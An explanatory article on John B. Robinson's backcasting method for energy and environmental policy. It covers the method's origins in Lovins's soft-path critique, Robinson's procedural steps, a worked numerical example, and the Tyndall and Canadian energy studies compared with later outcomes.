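# John B. Robinson's backcasting method: from Canadian energy studies to public workshops

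## When to backcast and when to forecast

In backcasting, a method of studying the future, the analyst describes a future that somebody wants, tests whether it is feasible, and works backward from it to the present to find the measures that would lead there. John B. Robinson, a Canadian energy researcher, formally set out the method in 1982 for analysing energy policy, and in 1990 extended it to environment and development problems more generally. The usual counterpart to backcasting is forecasting, in which the analyst estimates the most likely future from past data and present relationships.

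Forecasting estimates what will probably happen, while backcasting examines whether and how a chosen future can be reached. A utility buying fuel for next winter needs a forecast. A government that wants to be rid of fossil fuels in forty years needs backcasting, because even an excellent forecast describes the likeliest future, which may not include what the government wants. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed backcasting for changes over 20 to 100 years, far beyond the range of most planning.

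### Oil shocks, demand forecasts and the soft path

The method grew out of a dispute over energy forecasts. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 and the Iranian revolution of 1979 each sharply raised the price of oil. *To What End?* (Gardner and Robinson, 1993) attributes the surge of interest in analysing energy demand to these price rises and the interruptions of supply. Before these shocks, according to *Backcasting for a Sustainable Future* (Quist, 2007), forecasters had mostly projected past trends forward, predicted that consumption would rise rapidly, and looked to large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet the demand.

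Amory Lovins, a physicist who represented Friends of the Earth in Britain, attacked this practice in *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976), an article in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. He pointed out that as late as 1972 the US Federal Power Commission and the Department of the Interior were publishing demand forecasts that ignored both conservation and price elasticity (the degree to which people buy less of something when it costs more). He then compared two fifty-year paths. The hard path extended the recent past with more centralised supply, above all as electricity, and included 450 to 800 reactors and 500 to 800 huge coal-fired stations in the United States by 2000. The soft energy path combined efficient use with renewable sources matched to end uses in scale and quality, and used special fossil-fuel technologies during the transition.

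"Quality" here means the form in which energy arrives. By Lovins's figures, generating electricity wasted about two-thirds of the fuel, so a household that heats its rooms with electricity from a coal plant is paying for a high-quality form of energy to do a job that a lower-quality one could do. In end-use analysis, energy analysts ask first what service people want (a warm room, a trip to work) and only then how to supply it, which makes demand look much less fixed. Lovins cited a review of practical measures which found that the United States could nearly double its energy efficiency by about the turn of the century without changing anyone's way of life. By that estimate, the economy could keep growing for decades on roughly constant primary energy.

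Lovins called the reasoning behind the soft path "backwards-looking analysis". According to Quist, its premise is that future energy demand depends mainly on policy decisions taken now. If so, it is more useful for an analyst to describe one or more desirable futures and work back to the policies each would require than to concentrate on the likely future. A forerunner was the "normative forecasting" that Erich Jantsch described in 1967, which started from goals for technology.

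Robinson gave the method its lasting name, somewhat earlier than most accounts say. *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) and *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) both credit him with coining "energy backcasting" in 1982, and his formal statement of the method, *Energy backcasting* (1982), appeared in December of that year. But the word was already in print in *Decentralized Energy Studies* (Wallace, 1980), a compendium prepared for the US Solar Energy Research Institute and dated March 1980. It describes a study of Canadian energy futures that Robinson and seven colleagues published in August 1977, and calls their technique "backcasting", in quotation marks.

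### Robinson's case against relying on forecasts

Robinson made the general argument in two further articles. The first, "Backing into the future" (1982), was about the "methodological and institutional biases" in forecasts of energy supply and demand.

A forecaster who projects from past relationships has to assume they will stay stable, which is often reasonable in the short term. Quist judges that traditional forecasting works only over short periods and for well-defined, fairly stable systems, such as existing markets. Over longer periods, small differences in the assumed growth rate change how many power stations are planned. In 1976, US planners expected electricity use to grow by 6.5 per cent a year over the coming decade, or 88 per cent in total. Growth of 5.5 per cent a year would have given a total of 71 per cent. Lovins estimated that this one-percentage-point difference accounted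 for about 18 per cent of an energy investment programme costing more than a trillion dollars.

Almost anyone who forecasts for a living has an incentive to stay near the consensus. An analysis from Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, describes this incentive in oil forecasting. Breaks in a trend are very hard to predict, and a forecaster who holds the conventional view and misses one will have plenty of company. The analysis also argues that the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries created after the first oil shock, has had an institutional interest in persuading the world that oil demand will keep growing, though this is a critic's reading of the agency's motives.

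Together, the two biases can make a demand forecast partly self-fulfilling. A planner projects demand at the growth rate of recent decades, compares the result with existing supply, and finds a shortfall. Lovins quotes Walter Patterson on a British example, an official "energy gap" that only nuclear electricity could fill, although Patterson thought the data supported neither the gap nor the remedy. The shortfall is used to justify new power stations, which take years to build, so most of the money is spent before anyone knows whether the demand will come. Once the stations are running, their owners want to sell the output. If the government also holds prices down, as Lovins accused US policy of doing through subsidies and regulation, customers have little reason to insulate their houses or buy more efficient machines. Demand then rises toward the forecast, which makes the forecast appear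 to have been right.

Forecasts of energy demand don't always fulfil themselves. Lovins described a case in which heavy building programmes drain a utility's cash, the utility raises prices, customers cut back, and the new capacity stands idle. The Conversation's *Inaccurate energy forecasts are costing us the Earth* describes a similar outcome in Australia, where forecasters overestimated electricity demand because they had missed improvements in the efficiency of appliances and buildings, and billions went into infrastructure that turned out not to be needed. Even so, forecasts matter a good deal for policy, because acting on one commits money to new supply rather than to reducing demand, whether or not the forecast demand arrives.

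The argument is stronger over a long horizon. A government can do little about energy demand over two years, because the houses, cars and factories that use energy are already there. Over fifty years most of them wear out, and each replacement is a chance to choose differently. For this reason, a set of Canadian provincial studies in Wallace's compendium used a target date far enough off for capital to turn over and institutions to change. By then demand depends heavily on building codes, prices and transport policy, so a government that commissions a fifty-year demand forecast is partly asking the forecaster to guess the government's own decisions.

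Some later evidence shows how narrow the range of imagined demand can be. Gharde, Larkin and colleagues (2025), in *Decarbonising the UK Revisited*, looked back at more than 80 scenarios for the British energy system, most of them published between 2002 and 2009. Final energy demand fell from 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 2002 to 116 million in 2022. The only scenario with comparable data that came close to the 2022 level was a backcast, the "Red" scenario of the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute. Most of the others came from models used to find the cheapest energy system. Gharde (2025), in *The promise and the proof*, concludes that such models systematically missed what happened and that large cuts in demand are a matter of policy choice.

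I would not lean on this too hard as a contest between methods, and neither should a reader who has a method to choose.

The Tyndall Centre is assessing its own early work here. The 2022 figures for the scenarios are straight-line interpolations between a base year and 2050, and few of the scenarios were meant as predictions. Demand was low partly because of real gains in efficiency, but also because of weak economic growth, manufacturing that moved abroad and Covid-19. The backcasters also overlooked some possibilities. Every Tyndall scenario kept coal in the energy mix to 2050, but Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Still, the review shows that nearly all the modellers had not thought to examine a future that was well within reach.

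According to Quist, Robinson's second article, "Unlearning and backcasting" (1988), deals with how people might unlearn the dominant views about the future and how a wider group of users might take part in the analysis. If the obstacle is a settled belief about what is possible, a more accurate forecast won't remove it, because the forecaster works from the same belief.

### What "explicitly normative" commits the analyst to

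Robinson defines backcasting as "explicitly normative", meaning that it is concerned with what people want rather than what is likely. The Cynefin Co, a consultancy, reproduces this definition from a 1996 article by the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg. The analyst must therefore state the goal at the outset and test whether it is physically feasible, and cannot present the end-point, the described state of the system in the target year, as a prediction.

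An analyst can backcast from a goal without endorsing it. Kishita and colleagues point out that a study may start from a target without saying for whom it is preferable. The finding is then conditional: if a region is to run on its own renewable energy by 2050, its demand can't exceed a certain amount. Whether that is true doesn't depend on the reader's opinion of renewable energy. Robinson also wanted analysts to backcast from several goals so that policymakers could compare what each would entail, and he insisted that the results were not blueprints.

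Critics can fairly object that backcasting lets values into what ought to be analysis. An analyst who picks the end-point can present a preference as if it were the result of calculations, and readers may believe that it was. The standard reply is that forecasts contain values too, but unstated ones. In Lovins's account of official US policy, for example, planners assumed that growth in energy consumption was closely and causally tied to social welfare, and so treated continued growth as the thing to provide for. That assumption is implicit in a demand forecast's growth rate and does not appear among its stated goals.

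*Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to the British review, reports the same complaint among researchers. Several of the ten participants at a February 2026 workshop remarked that their field treats the status quo as apolitical and any departure from it as ideological. Modellers could assume more flying and more driving by 2050 without comment, while a scenario with less of either looked politically motivated. Ten experts at a meeting convened by a centre known for backcasting are hardly a neutral sample, but readers can easily check the example against their own reaction to the two assumptions.

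The reply shows that forecasters aren't neutral, but it doesn't show that backcasters state all their values, and the 2026 report contains evidence that they don't. The early Tyndall backcasts took a 60 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions as their target, which fixed the level of ambition before any analysis began. That target was explicit, but the scenarios also carried an unstated commitment to growth, since none explored a substantially smaller economy as a way to reduce demand. Forecasters also face a test that backcasters largely escape, because a forecast can be proved wrong when its year arrives, while a backcast isn't refuted if the world takes a different path.

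The Canadian paper *Towards a Philosophy and Practice of Energy Policy Making* recommends backcasting from possible goals as part of an objective approach to policy. It counts a process as objective if its design eliminates ignorance, bias and error. Careful feasibility work in a backcast can meet much of that standard. But choosing the goal is harder to treat as a matter of eliminating error, and Robinson's later work turned to who should make that choice.

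### Choosing between the methods

In 2006, Lena Börjeson and colleagues proposed a widely used classification that sorts scenarios by the question they answer. Kishita and colleagues set it out as follows:

| Type of scenario | Question | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | Estimating the likely course of a fairly stable system |
| Explorative | What can happen? | Preparing an organisation for widely different outcomes |
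| Normative | How can a specific target be reached? | Finding a route to a goal |

Forecasting belongs in the first row and backcasting in the third, though the third row also includes other methods. Börjeson and colleagues divided normative scenarios into preserving ones, which reach the target within existing social and economic structures, and transforming ones, which have to break those structures. Kishita and colleagues reserve the word backcasting for the transforming kind. If a city can meet its target by replacing its buses on the normal schedule with more efficient ones, it needs a budget and a timetable, and a backcast would add cost but little else. Mattias Höjer and colleagues made this check a separate step in their procedure. After setting the goal, the analyst asks whether it seems reachable without structural change. If it does, ordinary planning is enough.

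Dreborg's 1996 article, as Quist summarises it, lists the circumstances in which backcasting earns its keep:

- the problem is complex and persistent;
- it calls for major change;
- dominant trends are part of the problem;
- it involves externalities, costs that fall on people outside the transaction and that markets don't settle satisfactorily;
- the horizon is long enough for radically different options to develop.

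The most important condition is probably that the trend is itself the problem. A forecaster can then estimate how bad things will get but has no particular reason to find a way out. If the trend leads somewhere acceptable, projecting it is useful and takes little effort. Climate change meets all five conditions, while next summer's peak electricity load meets hardly any, so backcasting the load would not help a utility.

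Backcasters still need forecasts. Höjer and Lars-Göran Mattsson argued in 2000 that the two methods complement each other, and Quist describes two points at which they would use forecasting in a backcasting study. The first comes early, when the analyst compares the desired future with the most reliable forecasts available. If the forecasts show that future being reached anyway, the study can stop. The second comes after the analyst has described the desired future and is working out how to reach it. This requires models and ordinary forecasting tools to estimate the effects of, say, a fuel tax or a new railway. Kishita and colleagues place backcasting wholly outside the predictive category, but they also accept that a backcast can contain elements of prediction.

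Damsø and colleagues' plan for the Danish region of Zealand illustrates the first use with numbers. The goal was to supply all the region's energy from its own renewable sources by 2050. The researchers projected that demand, left unchecked, would rise from 96 petajoules a year in 2008 to 187 in 2050, while the renewable resources available by then would be 129 petajoules. The region would miss its goal by a wide margin on that trend, so ordinary planning would not be enough. They then estimated that efficiency and savings measures could cut demand in 2050 to 75 petajoules, which the resources could meet even though some energy is lost in converting them into heat, power and fuel.

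The planners learned from the forecast that they needed a backcast, and roughly how much energy savings would have to contribute. The forecast also affects how large the planned cut appears.Seventy-five petajoules is 60 per cent below the projected 187, but only 22 per cent below what Zealand used in 2008. Anyone judging such a plan needs to know which baseline the planners are using and how they estimated the growth in the projection.

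## Robinson's steps for carrying out a backcast

Robinson published two versions of the procedure. In the 1982 version, for energy and electricity, he turned Lovins's backwards-looking analysis into six steps. Quist singles out the central step, in which the analyst outlines the future economy by building a model of its final state. The analyst then develops an energy demand scenario that matches the model. The model comes first so that the analyst can work out energy demand from how much floor space, steel and travel the future economy contains.

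Robinson wrote the 1990 version for national studies of environment and development within the Human Dimensions of Global Change Program, a research programme on how people cause environmental change and respond to it. This version covers a broader subject than energy and can look further ahead, with a time horizon of 20 to 100 years. A definition on the wiki Process Arts, which mentions energy futures as the typical subject, puts the usual end-point 25 to 50 years ahead. Robinson also gave some guidance on including natural systems in scenarios of human activity. In a study of forestry, for example, the analyst has to check that trees grow back as fast as the scenario requires people to cut them.

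Kishita and colleagues report that many scholars have applied the 1990 framework and adapted it to their own problems. *Backcasting energy futures using industrial ecology*, for instance, bases a seven-step method on Robinson's and applies it to the Latrobe Valley, a coal-mining region near Melbourne.

### The six steps of 1990

Quist lists six steps. (Kishita and colleagues say seven, but name the same six.) In an energy study, the inputs and results would look roughly like this:

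| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Determine objectives | The problem, and the decision that the study should inform | Purpose, region, target year, number of scenarios |
| 2. Specify goals, constraints and targets | Criteria for what is socially and environmentally desirable | Conditions that the end-point has to meet |
| 3. Describe the present system and its material flows | Statistics on production and use | An account of the base year, by end use |
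| 4. Specify exogenous variables | Outside projections and the analyst's own assumptions | Fixed values for population, economic growth and so on |
| 5. Construct scenarios | All of the above, plus technical data | One or more end-points, with paths to them |
| 6. Analyse impacts | The scenarios | Social, economic and environmental consequences, and implications for policy |

In step 1, the analyst sets objectives for the study, not for the energy system. These include what the study covers, and leaving out something important can make the later results misleading. The British government's target of a 60 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 excluded international aviation and shipping because governments had no agreed way of dividing those emissions between countries. *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios—Part I* (Mander, Bows and colleagues, 2008) describes a Tyndall Centre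 study that included them. Government analysts had estimated that international aviation alone would add 14 to 21 million tonnes of carbon by 2050, while a 60 per cent cut would allow only about 65 million tonnes in total. A backcast without aviation could therefore have appeared to meet the target while actual emissions exceeded it by between a fifth and a third.

In step 2, a goal gives a direction, such as an energy supply that doesn't warm the climate. A target adds a number and a date. A constraint rules out some ways of getting there, for example by capping the land available for fuel crops. The criteria for what is desirable come from outside the analysis, and Robinson did not specify who should supply them. A target also needs a baseline, which is easy to misstate. Mander and colleagues describe their target in one place as 60 per cent below 1990 emissions, but they calculate it from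 2002 emissions of 165 million tonnes of carbon.

In step 3, the analyst has to decide how finely to divide the present system. Gardner and Robinson trace energy use through a chain. A household buys gas, a furnace turns the gas into heat, and the house holds in the heat to keep people warm. The overall efficiency is the furnace's efficiency multiplied by the house's. If a furnace delivers 80 per cent of the energy in its fuel as heat, a perfect furnace would save only a fifth of the gas, while good insulation might save much more. An analyst who records only the gas sold to households can't compare these savings.

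Material flows are the movement of ore, timber and other materials through factories into goods, and then to the scrapyard or back into production. They matter because making steel or cement takes a lot of energy that doesn't appear on household fuel bills. Gardner and Robinson cite a US government study which found that the energy embodied in imported goods and services (the energy used to produce them) equalled half of the country's direct energy imports. If a national backcast counts only fuel burned at home, the country can appear to succeed by closing its steelworks and importing steel.

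The exogenous variables in step 4 are those that the analyst sets and the model does not calculate. Compounding can turn a small error in a growth rate into a large one, as it can in a forecast. The Tyndall researchers, for example, compounded an average annual change for each sector over the 48 years from 2002 to 2050. A less obvious mistake is to treat something as exogenous when the policies in the backcast would change it. If the analyst takes car travel in 2050 from a transport ministry's projection, no scenario can include towns designed to reduce driving.

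In step 5 the analyst chooses technologies, a mix of changes in demand and supply, and a model to link them. None of the six steps is called "work backward". Quist points out that Robinson used the word backcasting only for the whole procedure. An analyst can therefore take a shortcut and plan forward from the present. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, observe that some analysts may actually work back from the future, while others outline the path from the present with the end-point in mind. An analyst who plans forward may start with measures already under discussion and never consider others. Working backward makes the analyst ask at each date what must already be in place. For a railway to carry passengers in 2040, for example, somebody has to choose the route and find the money many years earlier.

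Step 6 can be the weakest part of a backcast. The analyst has to choose criteria for judging the scenarios and then say what the results mean for policy now. Wilson and colleagues find that writers on backcasting have paid less attention to choosing specific interventions than to the earlier stages, so many backcasts are only weakly linked to present decisions. They propose treating this stage as a decision problem, in which participants state their objectives, separate ends from means, devise alternative policies and assess each one against the ends. In a heating study, warm homes without emissions would be an end and a sales quota for heat pumps a means. An analyst who confuses the two may reject a cheaper policy because it would lead to fewer heat pump sales.

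### The design approach to modelling

Quist calls Robinson's method "design-oriented", and it needs a different kind of model from those used for most forecasts. In a typical forecasting model, equations fitted to past data determine how people respond to, say, a higher petrol price. In a 1987 article, "The Design Approach to Socio-Economic Modelling", F. D. Gault and three colleagues proposed letting the user decide how far people drive or how warm they keep their homes. The model then calculates the physical consequences, such as the number of cars and the amount of fuel and steel. This lets the analyst test whether a future is feasible separately from whether anyone would want it. If behaviour were built into the equations, the model would rule out some futures merely because people haven't lived that way before.

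Two of the four, Hoffman and McInnis, developed this kind of modelling further in *Concepts for a New Generation of Global Modelling Tools* (1993), which proposes models of the whole world. These models use accounting rules to keep a scenario coherent. One rule covers stocks over time, so the number of cars on the road at the end of a year must equal the number at the start, plus new cars, minus scrapped ones. Another covers flows within a year, so the fuel a country produces and imports must equal what it uses, exports and stores.

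Hoffman and McInnis deliberately leave out some of the feedbacks that would bring such a system into balance. If the user's choices require more fuel than exists, the model shows a shortage and the user has to decide what to change. The model doesn't raise the price until people drive less. Hoffman and McInnis contrast this with the World Dynamics Model, the computer model behind the 1972 book *Limits to Growth*, in which the feedbacks were complete and human responses followed automatically from the state of the system. They think that model may have predicted collapse as much because of its structure as because of how societies really behave.

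A drawback of the design approach is that the accounts can balance even when they assume behaviour that nobody would adopt. A user can halve car travel by typing in a number. The Tyndall researchers partly guarded against this by choosing values within the range of historical changes since 1970. That makes a scenario more believable, but it also uses the past to limit the future, which backcasters are trying to avoid. This conflict probably can't be fully resolved, but the analyst can at least report which values go beyond anything that has happened before.

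The analyst usually has to rework the first scenario because its numbers don't add up. According to Quist, analysts repeat the work to avoid physical inconsistencies and to reduce or avoid adverse impacts. A physically inconsistent scenario can't exist, for example because people burn more wood each year than the forests grow. The analyst has to change it or, if every version fails, conclude that the goal is out of reach under the constraints, which is a useful finding. A scenario with unacceptable impacts could exist, but its dams might flood farmland that people want to keep. Somebody has to judge whether that harm is worth it, since calculation alone can't settle the question.

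Robinson later wrote, in a passage that Mander and colleagues quote, that users can repeat the process "until they reach a future scenario with which they are happy". This stopping rule is loose, so anyone carrying out a backcast should keep the rejected versions and the reasons for rejecting them. It is easy to relax a target over many revisions and forget it was once stricter.

### A worked example

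This example is invented. A region uses 1,000 units of energy a year and wants to run entirely on its own renewable sources in 40 years. Those sources can supply at most 700 units. The analyst assumes that every kind of activity (the space people heat, the distance they travel, the appliances they run) grows 1.5 times, so without any gain in efficiency the region would need 1,500 units. For each use, the calculation is:

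future demand = present use × growth in activity × energy per unit of activity, as a fraction of today's

| Use | Present use | First scenario | Revised scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 500 | 500 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 375 | 500 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 300 |
| Transport | 300 | 300 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 270 | 300 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 180 |
| Electrical services | 200 | 200 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 210 | 200 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 855 | 690 |

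The first scenario exceeds the limit by 155 units, even though heating has become twice as efficient. The analyst therefore cuts the energy used per unit of activity in heat and transport to 0.4 of today's level, which brings the total down to 690, within the limit. The analyst could also have met the limit by keeping the first scenario's efficiencies and assuming that activity grew by about 22 per cent instead of 50. The choice between more efficient machines and slower growth depends on what people want.

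The revised scenario has only 10 units to spare. Growth of 1.5 times in 40 years is about 1 per cent a year. At 1.1 per cent a year, demand would reach about 713 units and the scenario would fail again. Anyone judging this backcast should therefore examine the growth assumption closely.

The analyst then works backward from year 40. If heating equipment and vehicles last 20 years, those bought from year 20 onward will still be running in year 40, so all new sales must meet the 0.4 standard by year 20. If manufacturers need five years' notice, the government has to adopt the standard by year 15. Houses last much longer than boilers, so if part of the saving depends on insulation, many existing homes will need refitting.

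Working out the path also shows that most of the fall in heat demand comes in the last ten years, which the end-point alone does not show. If nothing improves before year 20, heat demand rises with activity to about 610 units. By year 30 roughly half the equipment meets the standard, but the region still uses about 470 units for heat, not far below today's 500. A region that cares about its total emissions over the whole period would want the standard much sooner.

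The example leaves out cost. Equipment that meets the 0.4 standard might exist but be far too expensive for most households. The example also leaves out the energy needed to manufacture the new equipment and the difference between winter and summer demand.

The example also does not match each supply to its use. It treats the 700 units as interchangeable, but 450 of them might be heat from wood and sunshine and 250 might be electricity. If the vehicles are electric, transport and electrical services together need 390 units of electricity. The region would then be 140 units short of electricity and have 150 units of unused heat, even though total supply still covers total demand.

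Gardner and Robinson give a way to measure poor matching. An electric resistance heater turns all of its electricity into heat, so by the usual measure it is 100 per cent efficient. Their second measure also counts the mismatch in quality that Lovins criticised:

ε = η × (C₂ / C₁)

Here η is the usual efficiency, C₂ is the minimum quality of energy that the task requires, and C₁ is the quality of the energy supplied. For the electric heater, ε is only a few per cent, but an analyst who looks only at η will conclude that there is nothing left to improve.

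### The Tyndall Centre's study of a 60 per cent cut

The Tyndall study ran in three phases, using a version of the method that Kevin Anderson, one of the researchers, had devised in 2001. In phase one, the team drafted eight end-points, two for each of four levels of energy consumption from 90 to 330 million tonnes of oil equivalent (Britain then used about 170). They described each one, translated the description into numbers for 15 sectors in a spreadsheet, matched a supply system to the demand, and revised the result until emissions came down to about 65 million tonnes of carbon. Twenty invited experts then reviewed the drafts, and the team kept four, one for each level of consumption. In phase two, another workshop of 20 people, mostly from organisations that deliver energy policy, worked back from 2050 to identify the changes needed by 2015 and 2030, and then the policies to bring them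 about. In phase three, academics and stakeholders worked in four groups to assess the scenarios' consequences for the natural environment, the built environment, the economy, and society and politics. Each group chose 12 criteria, scored the scenarios against them and weighted the criteria by importance.

Mander and colleagues report that one day was too short for the backcasting workshop, so the team developed many of the paths itself. Nobody attended all three workshops, and in the last one many participants wanted to argue about the content of the scenarios instead of assessing them. The researchers decided not to combine the scores and weights into a single result, partly because a point on one person's scale may not equal a point on another's. They also did not weight the four groups' criteria against each other, so the assessment did not show whether environmental criteria mattered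 more than social ones.

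## How the Canadian energy studies set and tested their targets

Like the Tyndall team, Robinson began with levels of energy consumption. In *Canadian Energy Futures* (1977), he and seven colleagues at York University in Toronto assumed several levels of national energy use for 2025, as Wallace describes it, then asked what technical and policy changes each would require. Two years later, analysts working with the environmental group Friends of the Earth began publishing studies of the ten provinces with the same target year. They started from the houses, offices and factories of 2025 and calculated how much energy those would need.

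| | York University study | Provincial studies |
|---|---|---|
| What the analysts fix first | National energy use in 2025 | The services people will want in 2025 |
| Population and economic growth | Left open, to be examined for each level | Official projections |
| Cost | Ignored | Usually a test that each measure has to pass |
| Active solar heating | A reduction in demand | A source of supply |

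### Starting from a level of energy use

Two federal departments and a provincial environment ministry paid for the York study, which compared the federal policies that soft and hard energy paths would require. The team considered two supply mixes, one that relied on conventional sources and one that used as much renewable energy as possible, with conventional sources making up any shortfall.

Because the team set the energy levels independently of population and economic growth, a reader can work out which combinations of population, income and energy efficiency each level would allow. An analysis with a built-in growth forecast would show only one combination. Suppose energy use is unchanged in 2025 but the population has grown by half. If income per person has doubled, the economy must use a third as much energy per dollar of output as it does now. If income per person hasn't changed,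 it can use two-thirds as much.

The drawback of a national total is that it doesn't show what people get from the energy. The total can be low because houses are well insulated or because they are cold. David Brooks of Friends of the Earth and Sean Casey of Energy Probe, a Canadian research group, raised this drawback in "A Guide to Soft Energy Studies", which Wallace reprinted. They found "energy targets" instructive, but thought the approach drew attention to the amount of energy and away from the activities it serves.

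The York team's treatment of solar energy makes its totals harder to compare with others. Suppose a region needs 100 units of energy and solar panels provide 30. If the analyst counts the panels as supply, the region uses 100 units and is 30 per cent renewable. If the analyst counts them as a saving, the same region uses 70 units, none of them renewable. Brooks and Casey considered the second method convenient during a transition but conceptually wrong.

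The team also deployed every measure that was technically feasible at the time, whatever it cost. The study could therefore show that a level of energy use was technically achievable, but not whether achieving it was worth the money.

In Brooks and Casey's figures for homes across Canada, demand for lighting and appliances rises from 110 petajoules in 1974 to 133 in 1990, falls to 80 in 2005 and climbs to 94 in 2025. The fall is probably delayed because households replace most appliances only every 15 to 20 years. Growth then offsets part of the saving. A government that looked only at the 2025 figure might have taken the rise before 1990 as a sign of failure.

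Brooks and Casey also reproduce a list of policy measures from one backcasting exercise. New homes were to need only 15 gigajoules a year for heating, cars were to become twice as efficient by 1990 and three times as efficient by 2025, and no new nuclear plants were to be started. Apart from the nuclear ban, these are mostly results that policies would have to achieve. A government could double the efficiency of cars with a standard, a fuel tax or a subsidy, and different people would pay in each case.

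### Building demand up from its uses

The guide came out of a workshop in Peterborough, Ontario, where the provincial analysts argued about discount rates, the price of solar collectors and how to tell backcasting from forecasting. They rejected a single format but agreed on some common standards. The procedure in Brooks and Casey's guide runs roughly as follows:

1. Divide present energy use by sector, function and quality. In Ontario in 1974, about a third of the energy needed was heat below 100°C, and only about a tenth was for work that really required electricity, such as lighting and motors.
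2. Project each activity from official forecasts of population, housing and industry, but do not accept the official energy forecasts.
3. Apply conservation measures no faster than people can plausibly adopt them, and multiply the savings instead of adding them. If insulation cuts a house's heating to 75 per cent and a heat pump then saves 30 per cent of that, the house still needs about 53 per cent. Adding the two savings would wrongly give 45 per cent.
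4. Match the remaining demand to renewable sources of suitable quality, and use fossil fuels during the transition.
5. Work backward from 2025 to find out what has to be in place and when. If the sun is to heat every office building by then, for example, the analyst calculates how many square metres of solar panel factories have to produce.

As in Robinson's method, the analyst repeats the calculation until supply and demand meet.

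Accepting official growth forecasts was a deliberate way to make the test harder. If renewable sources can supply a country that grows as fast as its government expects, critics can't say that the result depends on people making do with less. An earlier Ontario study shows how much growth in energy use efficiency could offset. It projected that shops, offices and other commercial buildings would use only 12 per cent more energy in 2025 than in 1974, even though it assumed that no existing building would be demolished.

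Using an official growth forecast hides futures with slower growth. It can also make a scenario inconsistent, because the forecast may assume oil projects and power stations that a soft path would cancel. Brooks and Casey admitted that soft path studies, like official ones, ignored such feedback between energy and the economy, and they warned that this was inadequate where energy production was a large part of a province's economy. Lovins suggested checking for a related mistake, in which the analyst keeps large export industries running to pay for oil that the country no longer imports.

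The guide's rule of thumb was that a conservation measure should pay for itself within three years for a business and five for a household or government. Analysts also had to compare the cost of new energy sources with that of other new sources. For example, they had to compare a solar heater with electricity from the next power station, which the utility would have to build at today's prices, rather than with cheaper electricity from a dam built twenty years ago.

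Not every team could afford this work. Wallace also lists a Saskatchewan Research Council study with a budget of $5,000 and four person-months that covered only physical and technical feasibility. Teams gave policy even less attention. According to Brooks and Casey, analysts had worked out an overall implementation scheme for only one province.

The provincial design is the better of the two for testing whether a future is feasible. Gardner and Robinson later argued that aggregate models of energy and the economy can't estimate technical limits or follow in detail how a change would come about. Robinson seems to have moved toward the provincial design, since his 1982 procedure, which models the economy first, is closer to the provincial studies than to his own work at York.

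### The national study of 1983

Brooks and Robinson then directed a federally funded study of the whole country. It appeared in 1983 as *2025: Soft Energy Futures for Canada*, and Robert Bott wrote a popular version, *Life After Oil*, with them. Separate teams covered every province, the Yukon and the Northwest Territories. Some of the provincial analysts took part again, including Yvonne Penning and William Ross, whose earlier papers on Manitoba and Alberta had appeared in *Alternatives Journal*.

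Robinson, Brooks and colleagues (1985) summarised the main results in *Determining the long-term potential for energy conservation and renewable energy in Canada*. After 28 months of work, they concluded that Canada could run its economy in 2025 on 12 to 34 per cent less energy than in 1978. Renewable sources, mostly biomass and hydropower, would supply over 77 per cent of that energy, up from 16 per cent. They judged this technically feasible and cost-effective.

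The studies assumed strong economic growth and moderate population growth, which can be roughly estimated from their energy ratios. Energy use per person falls to between two-fifths and half of its 1978 level, which implies a population about 1.7 times as large. Energy use per dollar of output falls to just over a quarter, which implies an economy about 2.5 to 3.4 times as large, or growth of 2 to 2.6 per cent a year. To combine that growth with lower energy use, Canada would have had to cut energy use per dollar of output by about 2.8 per cent a year for 47 years.

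According to a review by Victor (1983), the popular book *Life after Oil* claimed that the transition was economic provided that people compared all the options at their full cost. Current energy prices, on this view, reflected short-term political aims as much as scarcity. A measure could therefore be worthwhile for the country but not for a household paying a subsidised price, and a government that wanted the 2025 result would have to change prices or make up the difference another way.

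Victor predicted that the book and the studies behind it would be the main focus of Canadian debate on soft and hard energy for years. He was close to the work he was judging, since he taught in the York faculty where Robinson's group had done the 1977 study. He also noted that falling oil prices had already removed the urgency from energy policy. According to Connexions' *Friends of the Earth / Les Amis De La Terre* (1984), Friends of the Earth concluded that Canada did not need the hydro dams, nuclear plants and Arctic oil drilling that threatened the environment, and pressed government officials and members of parliament to adopt the soft path.

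### What Canada's energy use looks like now

The target year has passed, but the official statistics on energy use currently end at 2023. Natural Resources Canada's *Energy Fact Book* (2026) puts the country's total energy supply that year at 12,210 petajoules, of which 16.5 per cent was renewable and 76 per cent came from fossil fuels. The renewable share is almost exactly the same as the national study's figure for 1978.

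The renewable share falls far short of 77 per cent however one counts electricity, though the size of the gap varies a little. The official total counts hydropower at the energy content of the electricity, but divides nuclear output by 0.33 to allow for heat lost in generation. If hydropower were also divided by 0.33, the renewable share would be about 30 per cent. Brooks and Casey preferred to measure energy where people use it. On that basis, fossil fuels supplied over 75 per cent of demand in 2023, according to the 2026 outlook of the Canada Energy Regulator, a federal agency. Renewables would therefore have supplied less than 25 per cent even if they had generated all the electricity.

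Energy use hasn't fallen either. Secondary energy use, the energy used by final consumers, reached 9,093 petajoules in 2023, up 13 per cent since 2000, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Energy Fact Book, Fall 2026 Edition* (2026). Primary energy use, which also includes what is lost in producing and converting energy, was 12,538 petajoules. The gap between the two is much larger than the 12 per cent saving at the low end of the national study's range, so anyone checking an old backcast has to use the same definition for both years.

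Robinson and colleagues claimed that Canada could reach their end-point if it took the necessary measures, not that it would. Canada never adopted the programme as a whole, and Gardner and Robinson recall that interest in analysing energy demand waned after oil prices collapsed in the later 1980s. The gap between the end-point and the actual outcome is therefore strong evidence against reading "feasible and cost-effective" as "likely", but it doesn't refute the claim that the end-point was feasible.

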